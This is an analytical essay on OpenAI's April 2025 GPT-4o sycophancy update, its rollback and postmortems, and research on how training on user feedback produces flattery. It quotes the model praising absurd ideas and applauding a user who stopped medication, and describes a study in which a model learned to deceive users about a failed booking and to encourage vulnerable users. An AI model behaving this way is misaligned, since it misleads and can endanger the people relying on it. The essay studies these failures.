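# OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: how deep did the root-cause analysis go?

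## What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people. It praised plainly bad ideas, applauded users' anger and congratulated people who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two explanations of what had gone wrong, a short one on 29 April and a long one on 2 May.

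OpenAI conceded at once that the update was a mistake, so the debate is about how well the company understood it. A root-cause analysis should trace the failure back to the conditions that let OpenAI train a flattering model, pass it through its checks and release it. The questions are whether OpenAI did this or stopped at the most immediate faults, and whether it then revised the aims behind the update or corrected one error and kept them.

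### Sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic when it tends to agree with, flatter or validate users when it should correct them or be candid. Many definitions focus on facts and opinions. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes models that adjust their responses to fit users' views. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford research group on trustworthy AI, co-wrote a paper that treats sycophancy as giving up truthfulness for agreement, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025).

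OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), extends the term "sycophancy" beyond flattery to include validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The broader sense matters because much of what people tell a chatbot contains no factual claim it could get wrong. If someone is furious with their sister and wants to hear that the anger is fair, a model can fuel it without saying anything false.

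Sycophancy is different from warmth. Koyejo told Goldman that a helpful AI should resemble "a good friend who respectfully tells you when you're wrong". A model can be kind about a business plan and still point out that it will lose money. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic either. An answer is sycophantic when its substance depends on what the user would like to hear. A rough test is to ask the same question twice, with opposite opinions attached, and see whether the verdict changes. This works well for arithmetic and fairly well for essays. It works badly for distress, where the tone of a good answer should change with the person and somebody has to judge whether sympathy has become encouragement.

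### How OpenAI updates a model

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and, by the spring of 2025, had released five major updates focused on its personality and helpfulness. Each update went through the same basic process.

OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. This model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, and at OpenAI this has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people and existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to prompts. The training system scores those answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

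Each source of scores is a reward signal. OpenAI uses several at once, meant to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published principles, and whether users like them. Evidence of what users like comes from user signals, such as clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

How the signals are weighted matters as much as which signals are used. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the training system scores two of the model's answers out of ten. The candid answer gets 9 for accuracy and 4 for popularity, while the flattering one gets 3 and 9. If accuracy carries 80 percent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 8.0 to 4.2. If accuracy carries only 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.0, and training pushes the model towards flattery. This happens without anyone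 deciding that the model should flatter, and someone who checked only the list of signals would see no change. The numbers here are invented, and real systems may combine their signals in more complicated ways.

For each update, OpenAI's staff test small adjustments separately, combine the promising ones in a single model and evaluate that model before launch. The April update combined changes to the handling of user feedback and memory with fresher data, and the company later suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic.

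Besides training ChatGPT, OpenAI steers it with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company can change these instructions without retraining the model. Interconnects, a newsletter on how AI models are trained, pointed out that the April update changed the model itself as well as the prompt, so new instructions could soften the behaviour but could not restore the old model.

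### The Model Spec

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document that "defines how we want our AI models to behave" (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) had dated the version then in force 11 April, two weeks before the update.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a section titled "Don't be sycophantic". It says the substance of a factual answer should not vary with how the user phrases the question. The model may empathise with a user's reasons for holding a view, but should not change its own position just to agree. On matters of taste and judgement, such as a request to critique someone's work, the model should give constructive feedback and act as "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise.

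The Model Spec gives examples of approved and rejected answers. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about fast food in a hotel room. The approved answer compliments the poem's odd specificity, suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The rejected answer contains only praise. In another example, a user admits to cheating on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. The approved answer offers sympathy and help but declines to predict what she will do. The rejected answer assures the user that she will come round. The Model Spec forbids white lies like this, even when they would make someone feel better.

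The Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority, from platform rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override to guidelines that a model may drop when the context implies it should. The section on sycophancy sits between these, as a user-level default that users and developers can override only explicitly. A user can ask for a pep talk with no criticism, for example, but merely sounding excited or upset doesn't override the rule.

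OpenAI also warned in the document that its models in public use did not yet fully reflect it. The April update widened the gap between the document and the models' behaviour on sycophancy, which the document covers at length. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman he found it concerning that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

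### The release and the complaints

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model release notes* for that Friday list better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were meant to make the model more proactive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update improved both intelligence and personality. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that he also admitted the model "glazes too much" (slang for piling on praise) and promised a fix.

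Some of the flattery predated the update. In *Personality and Persuasion*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick described GPT-4o as steadily becoming more agreeable and flattering, a trend the April release amplified until it was widely noticed. Altman also soon blamed "the last couple" of updates, not just the latest.

Over the weekend, many users posted screenshots on X and Reddit. A favourite of the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) showed a Reddit user pitching a business that would sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and praised the user for thinking through production, safety and marketing. According to the post's title, it also recommended investing $30,000 in the business.

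Another user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, sacrificing three cows and two cats. According to CNN (2025), ChatGPT answered that the user had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment", and that the choice was not wrong, only revealing. The example is comic, but the reply follows the same pattern as the alarming ones, in which the model finds a value behind whatever the user has done.

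The alarming examples concerned illness. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) reproduced a message from someone who had stopped taking medication and left home, saying their family was making radio signals come through the walls. A doctor would read that as a possible psychotic episode. ChatGPT thanked the user for their trust, said "good for you" for taking control, and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which a user wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT supplied some, including a line about the "clean burn of hunger". Because the user had asked for affirmations, that exchange is at least as much a failure to refuse as a case of flattery.

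These exchanges need some care as evidence because they were tests. The toaster story was obviously invented, and the user who claimed to have an eating disorder was pretending. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* later made clear that the radio-signals message, which came from an account that specialises in criticising AI, was also a pretence. The tests show what the model could tell someone who was sincere, but not that anyone came to harm. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that, in a separate case, a Reddit user described ChatGPT endorsing a decision to come off medication, and that OpenAI declined to comment on it to the BBC.

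Others could not always get the same result. Del Valle reports in *New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman* that GPT-4o gave a more measured reply when an editor at The Verge entered the radio-signals text. The difference may be due to chance, since chatbots generate their answers partly at random. It may also be due to earlier messages, saved memories or custom instructions, which a screenshot may not show. A single screenshot is therefore not enough to establish how often the model answered that way.

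The evidence for the general pattern does not depend on the screenshots, though. When Goldman asked for feedback on an outline during routine work, ChatGPT replied with phrases like "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed this at first, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever say that an idea was second-rate. OpenAI, which could see far more conversations than any journalist, confirmed that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

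### The withdrawal

OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt. A version that users extracted told the model to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid sycophantic flattery, and OpenAI later confirmed that this was a temporary workaround (Willison, 2025). Altman wrote on X the same night that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he said parts of it were very good.

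On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The full rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully reach paying users later that day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). OpenAI retired GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

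It is unclear how many people used the flattering version, because OpenAI gave no separate count for the update in either of its explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's total audience at 500 million people a week, which includes people who did not open it during those few days and people who had chosen another model. The update presumably still reached a very large number of people, since GPT-4o was the default.

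OpenAI published its first, brief explanation on Tuesday 29 April. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised fixes. Willison thought the explanation was "relatively thin" and notable mainly for appearing on OpenAI's news site at all. On Friday 2 May, OpenAI published a second explanation, several times as long, that described how it had trained the update, what its checks had missed and why it had gone ahead with the launch.

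## What the two explanations say and where they stop

OpenAI's two explanations are attempts at root-cause analysis. NASA's safety office wrote a common definition of the term because the agency's own teams meant different things by it. *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) defines it as a structured method for identifying the root causes of an undesired outcome and the actions adequate to prevent a recurrence.

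NASA defines a proximate cause as an event or condition that came immediately before the outcome and directly produced it, and whose removal would have prevented it. A root cause is an earlier factor that helped create the proximate cause, and removing it would also have prevented the outcome. A contributing factor may have played a part, but removing it alone would not have prevented the outcome. NASA expects most failures to have several root causes, and tells its analysts to look for them in the organisation's budgets, policies and management decisions.

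NASA's example is a blown fuse. The lights go out, and someone replaces the fuse. If they ask why it blew, they find a short circuit and repair the wire. If they ask why the wire shorted, they find that nobody had maintained it because the maintenance budget was too small. Until somebody increases the budget, other circuits will keep failing in the same way.

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) describes weaknesses like that budget as latent conditions, the "resident pathogens" of a system. They come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and those decisions need not have been mistakes. At Chernobyl, the operators immediately triggered the explosion by switching off one safety system after another. An investigator who stopped there would not learn how the plant came to be in a state where they could do that.

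In OpenAI's case, the trigger was the release of one badly trained model. The lack of a release test for sycophancy was a latent condition. It predated the update and would have let through any other sycophantic model, regardless of what caused the sycophancy.

### Where to stop asking why

The fuse example follows a method that Toyota made famous as the "five whys". You ask why something happened, then why that happened, and repeat about five times until you reach something worth fixing. The method is easy to teach, but the person asking decides which answer to pursue and when to stop, so two competent teams can start from the same accident and reach different conclusions.

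Safety researchers have long known about this problem. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, observed that finding the causes of an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule" for ending the analysis. The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, writes that investigators may stop because they have reached a familiar kind of event or the first thing they feel able to correct, because they have run out of information, or because the next answer might embarrass the organisation.

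Leveson's account of the DC-10 airliner shows how stopping at a convenient cause can leave the way open for another accident. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor gave way, but the crew landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and devised a fix to stop handlers from forcing it, although investigators and a subcontractor's engineers had recommended changes to the aircraft's design. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed, and 346 people died.

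Hospitals have the same trouble on a smaller scale. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, describe a patient who received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the room and the double check had failed. The hospital introduced a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. Peerally and colleagues say that investigators often stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", one that leaves out whatever the organisation thinks it can't or shouldn't change. They also dislike the name "root cause analysis" because it suggests there is a single root cause.

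However, the deepest cause isn't always the best one to fix. If a hospital made it physically impossible to give a drug without scanning the patient's wristband, it would prevent most mix-ups without finding out why the staff were rushed. Similarly, a good sycophancy test that models had to pass before launch might protect ChatGPT's users even if OpenAI never worked out exactly what had gone wrong in training. Finding the deeper causes matters more for preventing the next failure, which may not be sycophancy.

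Under NASA's own stopping rule, analysts should keep asking why until they have identified the organisational factors, reached a problem that NASA and its contractors can't correct, or run out of data. The rule suits the ChatGPT case quite well. OpenAI trained the model, ran the tests and decided to launch, so nearly everything it needed to investigate was under its own control.

### From 29 April to 2 May

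In its post of 29 April, OpenAI gave a single cause. It had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI said that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models, but not that this update had used them in a new way. It did not mention its release tests, its testers' doubts or the decision to launch.

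In the post, OpenAI also treated the failure partly as a matter of taste. It said a single default personality can't suit all of ChatGPT's users, and it offered more personalisation and a choice of personalities as part of the remedy. That is a reasonable answer to someone who finds ChatGPT too chirpy, but a poor one to the messages about medication, because a person in the middle of a delusion may well choose the personality that agrees with them.

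By 2 May OpenAI had dropped this line of argument. It now linked sycophancy to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and called these safety concerns. It replaced "short-term feedback" with the more specific explanation that a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined with several other changes to weaken the primary reward signal. It also disclosed that some of its testers had been uneasy before the launch. Nobody outside the company could have known this, and it made OpenAI look worse.

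OpenAI also hedged more in the longer explanation. It called its account of the training an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". It said user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not hedge about the launch, writing that going ahead was "the wrong call".

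The difference makes sense because staff can recall or look up a decision, but finding out which of several changes made a model flatter users requires training versions without some of the changes and comparing them. A week after the launch, OpenAI reported no such experiment, so its caution was justified. But this leaves the best-known part of its explanation, about thumbs-up clicks, as the least certain.

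The proposed remedies also changed. On 29 April OpenAI promised to refine its "core training techniques" and to revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. On 2 May it listed six process improvements, all about testing, approving or announcing updates, and none about the reward signals. OpenAI may have considered its earlier promises still in force, but the 2 May post, in which it first explained what had gone wrong in training, contained no specific commitment to train differently.

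### The ladder of whys

OpenAI did not organise its post of 2 May as a series of whys, but its answers fit one.

1. Why did the model flatter? OpenAI combined the thumbs signal with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".
2. Why did the checks miss it? None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and in the A/B tests a small number of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were thinking about tone and style, and the hands-on testing produced no explicit warning about sycophancy.
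3. Why did OpenAI launch it despite the doubts? The company had favourable numbers on one side and subjective impressions on the other. It went with the numbers because the users who had tried the model liked it.
4. Why did users' approval weigh more than the testers' unease? Worries about a model's personality did not formally count as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI conceded that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it already tracked.

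The fourth answer is the last one OpenAI gives. It appears among the lessons near the end of the post, as something to improve and never quite as a cause. It is still significant, because a weak review process is an organisational factor in NASA's sense, and many corporate apologies stop well before identifying one.

OpenAI did not go on to ask why it had set up its process that way. It had forbidden sycophancy in its Model Spec, and its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Yet it had neither built a release test for sycophancy nor made the testers' judgement grounds for stopping a launch.

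OpenAI comes closest to explaining the missing test when it discusses personal advice. It said that people were consulting ChatGPT on deeply personal matters far more than a year earlier, and that this "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. That explains why OpenAI underestimated the stakes, but not why the test was missing, because the rule in the Model Spec also covers factual questions and requests for criticism of someone's work, which people had been bringing to ChatGPT from the start.

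Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of US federal agencies, points to the shrinking of OpenAI's safety staff in the year before the update and to a Financial Times report, two weeks before the launch, that the company had cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. Both are plausible underlying causes, but the brief shows only that they came before the update. One of its examples, the closure of OpenAI's "superalignment" team in May 2024, seems a weak candidate, since that team worked on controlling much more capable future systems. The reported cut in testing time is a stronger candidate, though extra time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look for sycophancy or to find out what was bothering the testers.

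The ladder also makes the failure look simpler than it was, because users' approval appears on it twice. OpenAI used approval as a reward in training and later as the reason to launch. It treated these as separate mistakes, one in training and one in judgement, but both came from taking what users liked in the moment as good evidence of what served them. OpenAI wrote that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly, which places the error in how it read the feedback. It did not ask whether it relied on that feedback too heavily. If it was relying too heavily, that reliance was a root cause in NASA's sense, and OpenAI could write a sycophancy test and still make the same mistake with some other model behaviour that users enjoy.

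### What a reader cannot check

OpenAI published no figures that would let anyone test its account. It did not disclose how much weight the thumbs signal carried, how far the primary signal had weakened, or the scores from the offline evaluations. It said the A/B tests involved "a small number" of users, but did not give the number, the length of the trial, or the margin by which people preferred the new model. It also didn't say how many testers had doubts, what they had written down, or who approved the launch.

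The lack of names is the easiest omission to defend. Software companies commonly write "blameless" postmortems, on the theory that people who fear public shaming will hide what they know. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, lists finger-pointing among the marks of a bad postmortem. The lack of numbers is much harder to defend by Google's standards. The chapter asks writers to quantify the damage, link their conclusions to data, and give every planned fix an owner and a verifiable result. It singles out "improve" as too vague to measure, and OpenAI used that word to describe its plans for both offline evaluations and A/B tests.

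Google's *Example Postmortem* illustrates this with an invented outage of a Shakespeare search engine, which goes down for 66 minutes and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries after the discovery of a new sonnet. The postmortem lists the trigger separately from the root causes. Each of the nine planned actions has a named owner, and three are already marked as done.

Google's guidance is mainly for documents that circulate inside a company, and OpenAI may well have a fuller internal account. OpenAI also had reason to withhold details such as the weights of its reward signals, which would interest competitors, but much less reason to withhold the size of an A/B test. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release, how the update had scored on OpenAI's internal measures and what score it had needed to pass. It added that OpenAI had published no technical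 details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

OpenAI also does not appear to have published a final assessment. On 2 May 2025 it wrote that it was still working to understand fully what had gone wrong. In September 2026 the same page still carried the words "early assessment" and linked to no later report. OpenAI deserves credit for explaining itself within a week, since Google's guidance praises promptness. But after sixteen months, its preliminary finding has become the final one by default, and the uncertainties in it remain unresolved.

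### How people received them

Simon Willison, who had found the first post thin, was delighted with the second and compared it to "a good outage postmortem", except that the fault was in an AI's personality. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model. He was also surprised that OpenAI had collected thumbs data for a couple of years but had apparently never used it this way before. The comparison to a postmortem fits the post's account of events, since OpenAI explained the sequence clearly and admitted a bad decision, but the post falls well short of Google's standard on measurements.

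Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had been criticising the company over the episode, also welcomed the fuller account but objected to the training on thumbs-up data that it revealed. He thought any such training was risky because nobody yet understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, gave OpenAI credit for the disclosure but thought it had drawn lessons that were too narrow. He noted that OpenAI would now test for sycophancy, but that it had tested only for particular faults before and the next fault might be one nobody had listed. He wanted the expert testers to be able to veto a launch if they collectively sensed something wrong, unless the people who wanted to launch could persuade them otherwise. He accepted that OpenAI had promised a version of this by treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

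Every additional check delays good updates along with bad ones, so one could argue that all this asks too much of a company that spotted its mistake within days. On this view, a fault that OpenAI can reverse in 24 hours doesn't justify extreme precautions. But OpenAI can't count on catching the next fault as fast. This one was so blatant that users were posting it as a joke. Georgetown Law reports a warning from AI experts that models may learn a more skilful sycophancy that is harder to detect, and users who don't notice the flattery won't complain about it.

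Mowshowitz also criticized OpenAI for not committing in its post to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. If those clicks caused the flattery, they could cause it again in the next update. Otherwise, the company had yet to explain the cause.

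## Did user feedback in training cause the flattery?

OpenAI attributed the flattery partly to user feedback. It said the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with the changes to memory and the fresher data, had weakened the primary reward signal. OpenAI never said what the primary signal measured.

On this account, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could cause problems in two ways. If the training signals share a fixed total weight, adding a new one reduces the influence of the others, even if the new one is sensible. If users also tend to reward agreement, the new signal encourages flattery. OpenAI thought both had probably happened. It had a decent reason for trying the signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

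### How a change in weights could tip the model

Some invented numbers show at what point flattery starts to win. A user shows ChatGPT a mediocre short story, and the training system scores two possible replies from 0 to 1. The candid reply gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback. The flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback carries a share w of the weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the totals are:

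- candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The candid reply scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one when feedback has no weight. Its lead shrinks as the feedback weight w grows and disappears at w = 0.375. The candid reply still leads by 0.02 at w = 0.35, but the flattering one leads by 0.02 at w = 0.40.

OpenAI also said that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Suppose OpenAI gives feedback a weight of 0.15, which cuts the candid reply's lead from 0.30 to 0.18, and that the memory change and the fresher data would each cut it by another 0.12. Any one or two of these changes would leave the candid reply ahead, but all three together would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.06.

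Training doesn't simply pick the winner, though. It shifts the odds. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far the odds move in an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is a measure of how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Take a model that starts out equally likely to give either reply, and set β at 10, which is another invented number. The outcomes are:

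| Changes included | Candid reply's lead | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
| Any one | 0.18 | 14% |
| Any two | 0.06 | 35% |
| All three | −0.06 | 65% |

In the top row, training on the primary signal alone cuts flattery from 50 percent to 5, which is consistent with that signal holding flattery in check. The next row casts some doubt on "harmless alone", because a single change nearly triples the rate of flattery. Someone who read only a handful of replies might well approve the change, since most would be candid, but counting the flattering replies would reveal the increase.

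Asking which change was the cause also makes little sense in this example. If any one of them is left out, the candid reply stays ahead, so the thumbs feedback caused the flattery in the same sense that the memory change did. The real changes may have contributed much less equally, but OpenAI would have had to train eight models to compare every combination of three changes.

### What people reward

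The example assumes that people score flattering answers higher, and researchers had evidence for this well before the April update. Companies commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers, then train a reward model (also called a preference model) to predict their choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 such pairs from a dataset collected by Anthropic, had GPT-4 label the answers on 23 features, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

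Sharma and colleagues then examined the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a well-written answer that agreed with the mistaken user. The model scored that answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, although on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Candid answers may therefore score poorly partly because they are curt.

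Using this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its criticism to the user's feelings and to repeat the user's mistakes. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one the preference model scored highest, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. So in 2023 it was already reasonable to suspect that human feedback contributed to sycophancy, but not to treat it as the whole explanation.

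Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined the preference data with a stricter measure in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They assume that a model should agree with a user who is right, so their automated grader judges whether each of the user's claims is valid and then rates the answer's agreeableness from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On 299 examples that three of the researchers had labelled, the grader matched the majority verdict 92 percent of the time.

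They applied it to 41,783 instances from three public datasets, each with a different kind of judge. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted between the answers of two models. In Community Alignment, a study meant to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries chose among four answers. For each dataset, the team calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

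| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims (points) | Gap, invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and in every dataset the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was also often strongest where agreement was right. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. These results are evidence against the simple explanation that people like flattery, so models trained on their choices learn to flatter.

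The results are less reassuring for invalid moral claims, where a user defends something indefensible, such as mistreating a friend. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the setting may explain some of the difference, since Arena voters may pick the answer they personally like, while annotators in a study about values may think harder about what a good answer is. If so, OpenAI should worry, because someone who rates a ChatGPT answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is much more like an Arena voter. The Arena's gap was also larger on high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than on low-stakes ones (7.8 points).

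If most users in a dataset are right about most things, people will reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may still learn that agreement itself is rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. They graded the choices without training any model on them, so their figures show what people rewarded but not how much those rewards would have changed a model's behavior.

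Shapira and colleagues address that question more directly because they tested reward models. They took factual questions and added a mistaken opinion from the user, such as a wrong guess at the answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers earned a higher average reward. On the rest, the correcting answers did at least as well.

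Next, the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, and increased the number of answers it picked from. As the number grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the theory's central claim that optimisation amplifies any bias already in the reward.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people may reward an answer because it agrees with what they believe. That bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because they share the prompt's mistakes and an independent rater often won't. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the messages, so if the conjecture is right, they should reward sycophancy more than ratings by hired staff do. Nobody has yet tested this on data like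 OpenAI's.

### Training on clicks

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also carries less information than a comparison between two replies. A user who rates a single reply has no more critical one to compare it with, and may never learn that the business plan it praised was hopeless.

About five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could teach a model to manipulate and deceive users. They had a language model play the users and give the ratings, and trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to earn its approval. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence and rewarded it for taking their side, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model learned to tell users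 that their flight was booked when the booking had failed with an error.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users vulnerable in this way, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from hints about their character and encouraged only them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard sycophancy tests. Mixing in ordinary safety data did not help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. When the team used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about the flight and began talking users out of the trip instead.

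The experiment showed a risk of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it explains only part of what happened at OpenAI. Williams and colleagues built settings in which harmful answers earned the most approval, and they trained on that approval with no competing reward for accuracy, whereas OpenAI's thumbs signal was one of several. The April model also flattered users so indiscriminately that people online noticed within a weekend, while the worrying model in the experiment behaved badly with only a few users.

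Meta described a setup much closer to OpenAI's in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users of its chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a "Love" reaction. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict those reactions. It combined this model with two others, one for helpfulness, based on expert annotators' choices, and one that penalised harmful answers. Meta relied on the last of these to counter any tendency of the Love reward to make answers less safe.

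OpenAI's idea of adding user approval as a reward and relying on other rewards to contain it was therefore not unusual. It works only for faults that the other rewards can detect. A safety model will presumably penalise instructions for making a weapon, but it may not penalise an answer that calls a dull poem luminous. To contain flattery, another reward has to penalise it and keep enough weight to make a difference.

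None of these researchers had OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, reward models or weights. Their work makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but it can't show how much of the April flattery came from training on that feedback.

### Other ways a model learns to flatter

Two recent studies of open models suggest that preference training contributes less to sycophancy than people have thought. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They found that most of it was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The next stage, which trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

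One of their tests covers behavior close to what people complained about in GPT-4o. It checks whether a model's advice validates the user, avoids plain guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The three models scored between 41 and 53 percent before fine-tuning and between about 75 and 84 percent after it. The preference stage then changed the scores by at most four points in either direction.

The type of sycophancy matters too. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model (one without post-training) already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt. But base models largely stuck to an answer they had already given when the user objected without offering a reason. After post-training, every model gave up its answer more often. Neither behaviour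 is the same as praising a bad idea, so there may be no single explanation of where sycophancy comes from.

The work on open models is about how sycophancy first gets into a model, whereas the question in April 2025 was why it jumped between two versions of a model that was already somewhat sycophantic. The finding that the preference stage usually adds little sycophancy doesn't rule out a badly weighted reward that added a lot. The open models also didn't learn from clicks in a live product. The two kinds of explanation are compatible. In Shapira and colleagues' mathematical model, training can amplify flattery only if the model sometimes flatters to begin with. Fine-tuning may supply the flattering answers, and a reward that favours them then makes them common.

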